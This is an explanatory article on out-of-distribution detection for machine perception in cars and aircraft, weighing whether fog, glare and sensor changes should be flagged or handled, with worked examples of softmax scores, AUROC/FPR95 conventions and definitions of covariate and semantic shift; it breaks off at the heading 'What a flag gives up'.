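# Weather, lighting and sensor changes in machine perception: whether to flag them or handle them

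## What a perception model, an OOD detector and a safety reaction do

A perception model is a program that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs and what kinds of objects are on it. In automated cars, drones and landing aids for aircraft, it is usually a neural network that engineers train on a large set of labelled images. Those images come from particular places, seasons, times of day and cameras. In use, the model encounters fog, low sun, darkness, a dirty lens or a replacement camera, and occasionally a kind of object that is missing from the training labels.

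Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the field that studies how to recognise such inputs. In-distribution (ID) inputs are those that count as part of what engineers trained the model to handle, and OOD inputs are the rest. Researchers disagree about which inputs belong in each group. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) say a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets "unusual scenes or objects" that were absent from training. Their survey treats new classes of object as central to the field, but a familiar street in thick fog is also an unusual scene. Some researchers want the model to keep working in the fog, others want a detector to raise an alarm because of the fog itself, and others want an alarm only if the model's output is wrong.

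Flagging an input means marking it as one for which the model's output should not be relied on. Handling it means accepting it and still producing a correct output under the changed conditions.

### One frame, from the camera to the brakes

In a car with a forward-facing camera, each frame goes to the perception model, which returns a list of objects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual output for each object as a box around it, a class label and a confidence score. The paper's model finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft and drops any box with a confidence below 0.695. In the car, the perception model sends the boxes it keeps to the planning software, which decides whether to brake, steer or carry on.

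So far nothing has asked whether this frame is one the model can cope with. That is the job of the OOD detector, a second piece of software that computes one number per input and compares it with a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, write it like this, with S for the score, x for the input and λ for the threshold:

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ; accept x if S(x) < λ

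A high score from the OOD detector means the input is suspicious. Some detectors compute the score from the image alone, for instance from its brightness, so they can run before the perception model does. Others use the model's internal values or its output, so they have to wait for the model. Dario and colleagues run both kinds in series. Engineers have to choose the threshold above which an input is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad inputs but also flags more good ones, so they have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to catch more bad inputs.

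A flag does not affect how the car drives until it triggers a safety reaction. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list the options: hand control to a human driver, brake, switch to a simpler controller or a backup sensor, or clean up the image (for example, by removing some haze) and run the model again. They also note that most studies of monitoring do not investigate what happens after the flag. This gap matters because a reaction can itself be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway.

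### Three frames

Three pictures from this camera will serve as test cases.

In the fog frame, a pedestrian crosses in moderate fog. Contrast is low and the outlines are soft, but a person can easily recognize the pedestrian. The model also draws a box in the right place and labels it "pedestrian".

In the animal frame, the light is perfect and a dog is crossing the road. The model's training labels had no class for dogs, so whatever it outputs for those pixels will be wrong, however sharp the picture. Ferreira and colleagues take this case from work on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes with a fixed list of classes.

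In the glare frame, low sun shines straight into the lens and most of the image is white. A pedestrian stands in the road ahead. The model has a "pedestrian" class, but very little of the person is visible, and the model labels that patch of the image "car".

Almost everyone would want the detector to flag the animal, but the fog and glare frames are harder to decide. Fog and glare change how a known object looks but not its correct label, so a rule that flags only new classes accepts both frames, including the one the model got wrong. A rule that flags changed conditions flags both, including the one the model got right. Flagging wrong outputs would sort all three frames sensibly, but the correct answers aren't available while driving, so a detector can only estimate which outputs are wrong.

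### The simplest score: maximum softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the score that later work usually uses as a baseline. A classifier first produces one raw number per class. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to each number and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive values that add up to 1. The largest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low MSP suggests that the input is unfamiliar or the output wrong, so 1 − MSP can serve as the suspicion score S.

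A model with three classes, pedestrian, car and cyclist, might give a patch of the fog frame the raw numbers 3, 1 and 0.5. Since e³ is 20.1, e¹ is 2.7 and e^0.5 is 1.6, the total is 24.5 (added before rounding), and the probability of "pedestrian" is 20.1 / 24.5, or 0.82. The table does the same for the other frames and for a pedestrian in clear weather, and all the raw numbers are invented.

| Image patch | Raw numbers (pedestrian, car, cyclist) | Probabilities | MSP | Suspicion (1 − MSP) | Output |
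|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clear weather | 5, 1, 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 | right |
| Fog frame | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.18 | right |
| Animal frame | 1.5, 0, 1 | 0.55, 0.12, 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 | wrong |
| Glare frame | 0.5, 3, 0.5 | 0.07, 0.86, 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.14 | wrong |

With the threshold at 0.30, the detector flags the animal and accepts everything else, including the glare frame, which the model labeled wrongly. At 0.10, it also flags the glare and fog frames. The glare frame's wrong output happens to have a higher MSP than the fog frame's output, so the score ranks the two frames in the wrong order, and no threshold can flag the glare frame without also flagging the fog frame.

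Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average MSP was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential, which turns a small increase in one raw number into a large change in the probabilities. (In the fog frame, raising the first number from 3 to 4 lifts the MSP from 0.82 to 0.93.) On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the MSP averaged 80% on the images their network got wrong, so an MSP of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. The MSP is still useful for detection because correct outputs tend to have a higher MSP than wrong ones, and a detector relies on the order of the scores.

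### AUROC and FPR95

The usual measure of that order is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad inputs caught against the share of good inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network reached 95% when they mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of scenes from another dataset. They also calculated the AUROC for telling wrong outputs from right ones within CIFAR-10, which changes only the labels on the two groups, and got 93%.

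AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in a car uses only one. Papers therefore also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. "Positive" can mean either in-distribution or OOD inputs, so the reader has to check which one a paper uses.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, then report the share of OOD images it also accepts. Their method, ODIN, rescales the raw numbers before softmax and slightly alters the image. In one test with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it reduced that share to 4.3%, from 34.7% with MSP. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive. Their threshold catches 95% of OOD images, and their FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags. Ferreira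 and colleagues list a different metric, TPR@95TNR, for which higher is better.

| Source | Threshold set so that the detector | Reported figure | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | accepts 95% of ID inputs | share of OOD inputs accepted | low |
| Zhang and colleagues | catches 95% of OOD inputs | share of ID inputs flagged | low |
| Ferreira and colleagues | accepts 95% of valid inputs | share of invalid inputs caught | high |

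The first two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same scores. If 94 of 100 OOD images score higher than every ID image and the other 6 score lower than every ID image, the AUROC is 94%. Liang and colleagues' convention gives an FPR95 of 6%, because only those 6 images are accepted as ID. The OpenOOD convention gives 100%, because the threshold must fall below every ID score to catch a 95th OOD image, so every ID image is flagged too. The AUROC is the same under both conventions because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive group and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

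### What each mistake costs

Benchmark figures count images. To say what a mistake costs in a vehicle takes some vocabulary from safety engineering.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These include environmental and time-of-day restrictions, according to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body. For example, the ODD of Dario and colleagues' runway finder allows only clear daylight without fog or rain.

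A hazard is a potential source of harm in the behaviour of the whole system, such as a car failing to brake for someone, not an error in one model output. Hazards can occur even when no part is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists poor robustness to "diverse environmental conditions" among the causes of hazardous behaviour in systems without faults.

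Availability is the share of time a function is in service and its own alarms have not withdrawn it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines it more broadly as a product's capability to provide its function on demand, under given conditions, over its lifetime.

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. If it misses a bad input, a wrong output reaches the planner, and the car may drive on towards a pedestrian whom the model has labelled as something else. If it flags a good input, it withdraws a working function. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, treat the first as a loss of safety and the second, in the simple case of classification, as a loss of availability. They add that some wrong outputs are more dangerous than others. A car that overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement will often drive as it would have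 if it had detected them.

Dario and colleagues measured both losses on 2,212 synthetic landing images, first unaltered and then with fog, extra brightness and other defects added by software. They ran three monitors on the unaltered images. The first compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the ODD. Altering an image changes neither, so they ran only the other two monitors on the altered images. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within their ranges in the training set. The third checks whether the model's internal values resemble those it produced for correct outputs in training. The table gives the results of the second and third monitors for unaltered images, the middle strength of fog and the strongest brightness, as percentages of all images in the row.

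| Images | Model wrong | Monitor checks | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and let through | Right but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Unaltered | 20.2 | internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | image properties | 19.9 | 6.2 | 58.7 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | internal values | 5.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| Strongest brightness | 60.5 | image properties | 60.5 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
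| Strongest brightness | 60.5 | internal values | 20.4 | 40.1 | 9.8 |

The fog rows show the same situation as the fog frame, but over many images. Medium fog lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 79.8% to 73.9%. The image check still flagged most of the foggy images, and so discarded nearly four in five of the correct outputs. The check on internal values kept most of the correct outputs but let through nearly four in five of the wrong ones. Under strong brightness, the test condition closest to the glare frame, the model failed on most images, so flagging them all, as the image check did, looks far more reasonable.

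The test raised brightness uniformly, which is not the same as sun in the lens. It also counted an output as wrong if the model's box overlapped the true one by less than 70%, a strict threshold, so some of the "wrong" outputs were close to correct. Dario and colleagues use "residual hazard" to mean the share of wrong outputs let through, not dangerous behavior by the whole aircraft.

They are willing to accept a high rejection rate for images like these because they consider such corruptions relatively rare in practice. That may well be true of sensor noise, but an operator in a town with fog every third winter morning would have to reassess whether that rate is acceptable.

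## How semantic and covariate shift are defined, and where the line blurs

The argument over what to flag depends on the distinction between covariate shift and semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. For example, a pedestrian in fog looks different but should still be labeled a pedestrian. Semantic shift introduces classes that were not among the training labels, such as the dog in the animal frame. The term "covariate shift" comes from statistics, where it has a narrower meaning, and the glare frame fits one meaning but not the other.

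### The statistical definition

Here, x is an input and y is its label. P(x) is the probability of each input, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given that input.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied data such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. To correct for this, Shimodaira weights each observation by its input's density in the population divided by its density in the sample. Suppose 5% of a car's training images show fog, but 40% of images will in the town where it will drive. Each foggy training image gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, and each clear one a weight of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63.

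Shimodaira showed that, for large samples, these weights are the best choice if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels. If the model can reproduce that relation, ordinary unweighted fitting is best. In this original form, covariate shift does harm because a limited model fits the common training inputs at the expense of those it will later receive. Reweighting also requires some fog images in the training set, because it cannot add missing ones. With none, the weight for fog would be 0.40 / 0, which is undefined.

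Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, compared the definitions then in use and found that they contradicted one another. One earlier paper had even defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x). They proposed this instead:

P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x), while P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x)

In one example of covariate shift, the input x is a single number. Training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and test inputs cluster around −1 and 1. In both sets, the probability of one of the two classes is 1 / (1 + e^(−x/0.2)), which is above 99% at x = 1 but only 73% at x = 0.2. The test set is harder because it has more inputs near zero, where the class is less certain, even though the labelling rule hasn't changed.

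Moreno-Torres and colleagues limit their definition of covariate shift to problems in which the input causes the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use other terms when the label causes the input, as in medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. In those problems, they call it concept shift when P(x|y), the way each class looks, changes while P(y), the frequency of each class, stays the same. Later writers often drop the causal restriction on covariate shift.

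A road image seems to belong with the diagnosis, because the pedestrian causes the pixels. Fog changes how pedestrians look without changing how many there are, so under this scheme it is concept shift. It can keep its usual name, covariate shift, only if y means the label that an annotator writes down after looking at the image. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes covariate shift as the natural assumption where x causes y, then illustrates it with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and has to label cartoons of them. The difference between what is in the road and what an annotator would write becomes important when the annotator can't see the pedestrian.

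### What the terms mean in OOD detection

In their survey, Yang and colleagues define covariate shift more loosely, as a change in P(x) while the possible labels stay the same. Their definition includes changes of style and domain, and even adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Semantic shift changes P(y) and also P(x), because new kinds of thing look different.

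Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, a paper that introduces a dataset of new classes, call the two kinds "label-preserving" and "label-altering". They define semantic shift by the sets of labels in training and testing, which must have no member in common:

Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅

For covariate shift, they keep the statisticians' condition that P(y|x) stays fixed, but they also describe it as a shift that involves only training classes, which is a different condition. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian in any amount of glare, so the frame involves only a training class, but the pixels may not indicate "pedestrian" as they did before.

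Both formulas also describe whole collections of images, but a detector in a car judges one frame at a time, and a single foggy image has no distribution of its own. Disjoint label sets are easy to arrange in a benchmark but never occur on a road, where the dog in the animal frame appears alongside cars and people. In practice, researchers check whether the class of each image or object was on the training list. Full-spectrum detection, which flags new classes and accepts known ones in changed conditions, requires a definite answer for every test image.

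*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines covariate and semantic shift as conditions on a single sample. ("Corner case" is the driving literature's term for a rare and difficult situation.) In the covariate case, P(x) is close to zero for the image as a whole, but P(y) is above zero because training included the label. In the semantic case, P(y) is close to zero for something in one part of the image, while the image as a whole remains familiar.

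Their definition depends on the training set, so fog stops being a corner case once engineers add enough foggy images. They contrast this with an earlier scheme that listed traffic jams as anomalies, pointing out that existing "Level 3" systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

However, an image can be far from the training data without being difficult. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on Cityscapes, modelled the average internal values it produced for the training images, and scored new images by how improbable their values were. The AUROC was 99.9% both for ACDC, which contains real fog, rain, snow and night, and for A2D2, a driving dataset they had chosen to represent a minor change of domain. An engineer therefore can't use the score to tell which of the two is hazardous.

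### A cat among dogs and vehicles

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give an example of a shift that is hard to classify even when the photograph is sharp. A model trained on two classes, "dog" and "vehicle", receives a picture of a cat. This is semantic shift, because "cat" was not a training label. But the training data did not require the model to learn what distinguishes dogs from other animals. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and in that case the cat is another animal with an unfamiliar appearance. They call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

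The training labels alone aren't enough to decide the matter, because "dog" and "animal" fit every training image equally well. The three researchers avoided the problem in their own dataset by leaving such classes out. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, to find the most general classes that would still separate the training labels, and excluded candidates that fell inside them. This makes the test cleaner, but a car on the road can't control which animals it encounters.

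The same ambiguity arises on the road. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), a study of classification and object localisation under distribution shift, uses the parent classes "pedestrian" and "vehicle". Under these classes, a concrete mixer is a known class with an unfamiliar look, and so is a seated person if everyone in the training data was standing. A traffic cone belongs to neither class, so the study counts it as OOD. If the study had used separate classes for cars, buses and delivery vans, the concrete mixer would be a new class too.

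One way to choose the level is to look at how the planner uses the label. If the car brakes in the same way for every large animal, labeling a deer a "dog" makes no difference, and the deer is best treated as an odd-looking member of a known class. The mistake matters if the planner is designed to anticipate an owner near a dog and more deer behind a deer. The right level depends on the design of the car, so no benchmark can set it for everyone.

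### When the pixels no longer hold the label

In the fog frame, the blurred outline of a person still has the label "person". P(x) has changed and P(y|x) has not, so this is covariate shift under both definitions.

Dense fog is different. Take a featureless grey patch in the lane ahead, and suppose that a pedestrian stands in that spot in 1 image out of 200. In clear weather a pedestrian almost never looks like plain grey (say 1 time in 1,000), while empty road does half the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the grey patch contains a pedestrian:

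P(pedestrian | grey) = P(grey | pedestrian) × P(pedestrian) / P(grey)

= 0.001 × 0.005 / (0.001 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 1 in 100,000

In dense fog the patch is grey whether or not anyone is there. P(grey | pedestrian) and P(grey) are then both 1 and cancel, so P(pedestrian | grey) equals P(pedestrian), or 1 in 200. That is 500 times the probability in clear weather, and a model that learned the clear-weather rule perfectly will understate the risk by that factor. These figures are invented, but P(y|x) equals P(y) whenever the pixels look the same for every label.

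The statistical condition therefore fails. Moreno-Torres and colleagues recognize problems in which P(x) and P(y|x) both change, but describe them as rare and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". The looser definition still classes the image as covariate shift, because the hidden pedestrian belongs to a training class. A model tested on a benchmark that follows this definition must then be right about a person whom nobody could find in the picture.

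Taking y as the annotator's label restores the statistical condition, but the labels can then omit objects that are present. If fog hides a pedestrian in the lane, an annotator who sees only grey will write "road", and the benchmark will count the model's prediction of "road" as correct. Synthetic fog causes the opposite problem, because researchers add it to clear images and keep the original labels, which include objects that the fog has hidden.

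The boundary can even fall within a single image. In the usual optical model of fog, the share of an object's contrast that survives over d metres is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog. At β = 0.02, an object that would differ from its background by 100 grey levels in clear air differs by 55 at 30 metres, 14 at 100 metres and 2 at 200 metres. A pedestrian at 30 metres is therefore a case of covariate shift, while one at 200 metres has practically vanished.

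Schmidt and colleagues measured the effect of three densities on Cityscapes images. Accuracy in the table is the average overlap between each class's true regions and the regions marked by P2F, their better network.

| Fog density β | AUROC for detecting the fog | Accuracy of P2F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| 0.02 | 98.5% | 68.5% |

Light fog was hard to detect and had little effect on the network's performance. At the highest density, the detector recognised the fog almost every time, although the network kept most of its performance. An average score over the whole image can stay high even when the network misses everything beyond 150 metres, because distant objects take up few pixels.

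When snow covers lane markings, a better camera wouldn't help. The map still shows the markings, but drivers follow the wheel tracks, and it isn't obvious which of the two should count as the correct label. Rain can add false information. A lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, sometimes picks up a reflection from a raindrop and records a point in empty air. One could call that point either noise in a known scene or an object of a class that training never covered.

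### Both shifts in one frame

A fallen crate in fog combines a new class with changed conditions. Schmidt and colleagues count a case as semantic shift only if the rest of the image looks familiar, so they treat this combination separately. To study it, they added synthetic fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of unexpected obstacles on the road.

Fog affected two networks that mark unknown objects pixel by pixel differently. FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of obstacle pixels. For U3HS, it rose from 26% in clear weather to 45% in the lightest fog, while for P2F it stayed between 15% and 18% at every density. A separate weather detector scored each whole image, and its AUROC rose from 60.5% in the lightest fog to 88.2% in the densest.

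The separate detector was necessary. When Schmidt and colleagues tried to detect bad weather by averaging U3HS's per-pixel uncertainty over the whole image, the AUROC on ACDC was 29.5%, much worse than guessing. They explain that the network's uncertainty responds to small, coherent unknown objects and not to changes that cover the entire image. The distinction between semantic and covariate shift therefore matters in engineering, even when a single frame contains both. With only one ID or OOD label per image, the planner can't distinguish a problem caused by the crate from one caused by the fog.

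### Grading shifts by degree

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that there is a line between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. They compare the problem to the Sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet the heap disappears if enough grains are removed. Similarly, no particular amount of difference turns an ID image into an OOD one. Some benchmarks count an "African bush elephant" as OOD when "African elephant" is a training class, or count a picture of an athlete as OOD although it plainly shows a T-shirt, which is also a training class.

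The IS-OOD benchmark (for Incremental Shift) instead measures how far each image has shifted from the training data. It grades 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, against ImageNet-1K, the smaller set used for training. Each image gets a level from 1 to 8 for semantic shift and another for covariate shift, which makes 64 groups.

The grading relies on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and its description get similar lists. Long and colleagues look for a rotation of these lists that puts content in the first half and style in the second. They learn the rotation from text alone, because text is easy to vary one aspect at a time. From a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", they make one variant with a different object and one with a different style. They adjust the rotation until changing the style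 barely affects the first half and changing the object barely affects the second. They then apply the same rotation to images and grade each image by its distance from close neighbours in the training set, measured separately in each half.

As a check, they classified ImageNet-1K pictures using each half alone. Accuracy was 67.5% with the content half and 7.3% with the style half, compared with 70.1% with the full list. The style half's accuracy is low but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the separation is good but incomplete.

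Long and colleagues tested eight detectors, using one group at a time as the OOD set. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. For MSP, the baseline score, AUROC rose by about 5.6 points with each semantic level and fell by about 2 with each covariate level. A low AUROC at the lowest semantic level is hardly a failure, because those images show almost the same things as the training set.

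Measured by these levels, the two shifts also tend to occur together in ordinary photographs. Of the 43,793 images with the strongest covariate shift, 88% also have the strongest semantic shift, and none has the weakest. A detector that responded only to strange styles would therefore seem to be good at finding new classes. To separate the two shifts, Long and colleagues generated images in 51 artistic styles, with equal numbers in every group. On these images, the AUROC of one detector, MDS, rose by 2.9 points per covariate level and 2.7 per semantic level. On the real photographs, MDS had performed worse as covariate shift increased. Their explanation is that a moderate change of style obscures the content, whereas a drastic one, such as a paper cut-out, looks unfamiliar in itself.

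Grading describes a test set better than a yes or no does, but the paradox returns as soon as a detector needs a threshold. The scale also relies on CLIP to measure similarity, which may not suit driving. A life-size photograph of people on a billboard is close to real pedestrians in both content and style, but a car shouldn't brake for it. The generated images also can't represent the glare frame, because Long and colleagues left out styles that badly distort the content.

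### Corner-case levels and the medical survey

Automated-driving engineers were classifying difficult situations before they adopted the terms of OOD detection. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) sort these situations into five levels by how hard they expect detection to be. The table also shows where Schmidt and colleagues place each level.

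| Level | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues | Kind of shift, according to Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | setting sun blinds the camera; leaf on the windscreen | covariate |
| Domain | streets after heavy snow; traffic on the left in Britain | covariate |
| Object | bear in a residential street; person with a wheeled walking frame | semantic |
| Scene | fallen tree on the road; crowd at a demonstration | partly both |
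| Scenario | person steps out from behind a parked trailer | partly both, or neither |

Some of the examples don't fit their categories well. Like the cat, the person with the walking frame is ambiguous, since a model may treat the pair as an unusual pedestrian or as something new. Driving on the left changes P(y|x) as well as the scenery for a model that labels lanes as "ours" or "oncoming", and this change has nothing to do with image quality. A nearly identical picture now has the opposite correct answer.

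The person behind the trailer fits neither kind of shift, because everything in the frame is familiar and the danger is something the camera can't see yet. Schmidt and colleagues call these observability cases and say that the missing information has to come from earlier frames or prior knowledge. Severe glare also fits that description, although they class overexposure as covariate shift.

Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the levels to radar and lidar. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, reproduce the resulting chart, in which an event's level depends on the sensor. Rain and snow are domain-level cases for radar. A dust cloud is an object-level case for lidar, presumably because the laser returns from it form a shape. Lidar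 also has a physical-level case unrelated to weather, in which black cars disappear. A car with several sensors may therefore have a new object on one sensor, a new domain on another and no change on a third, all at the same time.

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, find the division into semantic and covariate shift too coarse for a different reason. They imagine a model that tells two lung conditions apart on ordinary chest X-rays. It receives two images of patients with one of those conditions, a low-contrast X-ray and a slice from a CT scan. Both are covariate shift, because the condition is one of the model's two classes. The model may well classify the X-ray correctly, but its output for the CT slice is meaningless.

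Hong and colleagues add a third kind, contextual shift, for images of the wrong type or the wrong part of the body, which they say a system should reject without hesitation. Covariate shift still covers changes in the angle of view, image quality, scanning procedure and patient group, while semantic shift covers new diseases. In driving, a parallel to contextual shift would be connecting a thermal camera to a model trained on colour images.

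The third kind is useful because it separates inputs the model was never meant to handle from inputs that are merely worse than usual. It still depends on training, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. If a model learned from both CT and MRI scans, neither is out of context. The third kind also doesn't cover the glare frame, because Hong and colleagues list overexposure under image quality. An X-ray too overexposed to show the lungs would therefore count as covariate shift, as would one that is only a little pale.

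### Which cases the distinction settles

The next table applies both definitions to the cases above. "Loose" means the object's class was a training label, and "strict" means P(y|x) is unchanged.

| Case | New class? | Covariate shift, loose sense? | Covariate shift, strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in moderate fog | no | yes | yes |
| Dog, when no training class includes animals | yes | no | no |
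| Pedestrian lost in glare or dense fog | no | yes | no |
| Cat, when the classes are "dog" and "vehicle" | depends on what "dog" covers | depends | depends |
| Fallen crate in fog | yes | for the rest of the scene | only where objects remain visible |
| Oncoming lane after the Channel Tunnel | no | no, the correct label changes | no |
| Person hidden behind a trailer | no | no, nothing looks different | no |

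Only the first two rows are clear cases. Classifying the cat depends on how broad the classes are, which a system's designers can decide and write down in advance. Classifying the glare case requires someone to judge, for each image or region, whether the label is still recoverable, and few datasets include that judgement. Even in the clear cases, the type of shift doesn't determine what a detector should do. People who agree that the fog frame is covariate shift still disagree about whether the model should handle it or a detector should flag it.

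## The case for handling changed conditions

People who want the model to handle the fog frame, and the detector to accept it, usually rely on an argument from Yang, Zhou and Liu's *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Benchmarks at the time either left out pictures of known classes in changed conditions or counted them as OOD. *Generalized ODIN*, a detection method from 2020, counted them all as OOD, according to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky. Yang, Zhou and Liu counted these pictures as ID instead. Their journal version (2023) keeps the argument, and papers on new detectors, such as *COOkeD* (2025) and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still use the full-spectrum labels.

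The 2022 paper rests mainly on the aim of machine learning. Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes Yang and Liu, added points about human perception and about abstaining when they built OpenOOD v1.5. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Machine learning aims to generalise, which means working on inputs that differ from the training data.
2. A person still calls a blurred dog a dog.
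3. A system that flags the blurred dog abstains where it could have answered.
4. Pictures of known classes in changed conditions therefore belong with the ID images.

### Generalisation as the aim

Yang, Zhou and Liu call generalising beyond the training distribution the primary goal of machine learning, and say that treating changed appearance as a sign of out-of-distribution (OOD) data contradicts that goal. No training set covers every street in every light, so a detector that flagged every departure from the training images would flag much of an ordinary drive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), which is otherwise critical of the field, agrees that graceful generalisation may suit many real uses better than detection, at least when the covariate shift is mild.

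*COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier "should be able to classify them", but an ordinary classifier often can't classify the covariate-shifted images in Yang, Zhou and Liu's own benchmarks. Their DIGITS benchmark uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for training and counts USPS (scanned digits from the US post) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as covariate-shifted ID. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that a small network, after ordinary training on 10,000 MNIST images, labelled 76.9% of USPS digits correctly but only 27.8% of SVHN digits, where guessing would give about 10%.

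The same problem affects CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs that the OBJECTS benchmark counts as in-distribution. At the highest of the set's five severity levels, a standard network's accuracy was 67.28% with weather effects, 56.73% with blur and 30.02% with noise, according to *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (2021).

A defender can reply that low accuracy is a fault in the model, and that calling the images OOD would excuse it. There is evidence that training can reduce the fault. The best method in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* alters the colour, texture and geometry of the same 10,000 images to simulate unfamiliar sources, and reaches 70.1% accuracy on SVHN and 96.0% on USPS. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) found that error on an unseen source also generally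 fell as real training sources were added, although the pattern was weak or erratic for two of the target sets.

But progress has not been steady. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that no specialised method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. The reply is a good reason to keep improving models, but it doesn't help an engineer whose current network misreads seven in ten house numbers.

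### The human yardstick

Zhang and colleagues imagine an annotator sorting pictures of dogs and cars. The annotator wouldn't mark a dog as unknown just because the picture was blurry, so a detector that does this differs from human judgement. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) had already pointed out that human vision copes with changes that cause computer vision to fail.

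In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed a safety requirement that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They tested which changes people tolerate by showing about 2,000 participants pictures with eight kinds of alteration, and measured the visual change on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit for artificial frost was 0.84, so a model meets the requirement only if its accuracy on pictures with frost up to that level is no lower than on the unaltered pictures.

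This version of the premise has an upper limit, whereas the full-spectrum rule has none. The limit matters because people fail too. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, gave 7,718 participants pictures with 14 kinds of corruption. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose among 16 categories. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then, beyond a turning point, quickly. (A driver has longer to look than a fifth of a second, so the turning point on a road may come later.)

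None of the 21 networks in the study matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur, the case in Zhang and colleagues' example. But three networks did better than people under the heaviest Gaussian noise. Using human recognition as a guide can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a network can recognise.

The premise still holds as a claim about the correct label, which for the fog frame is "pedestrian" whether or not a given network produces it. But a person might see nothing in the glare frame either, so the comparison with human vision gives no reason to accept that frame. A driver who recognises a pedestrian in fog also notices the fog and may slow down, but an annotator choosing between "dog" and "car" has no way to record the fog.

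### What a flag gives up

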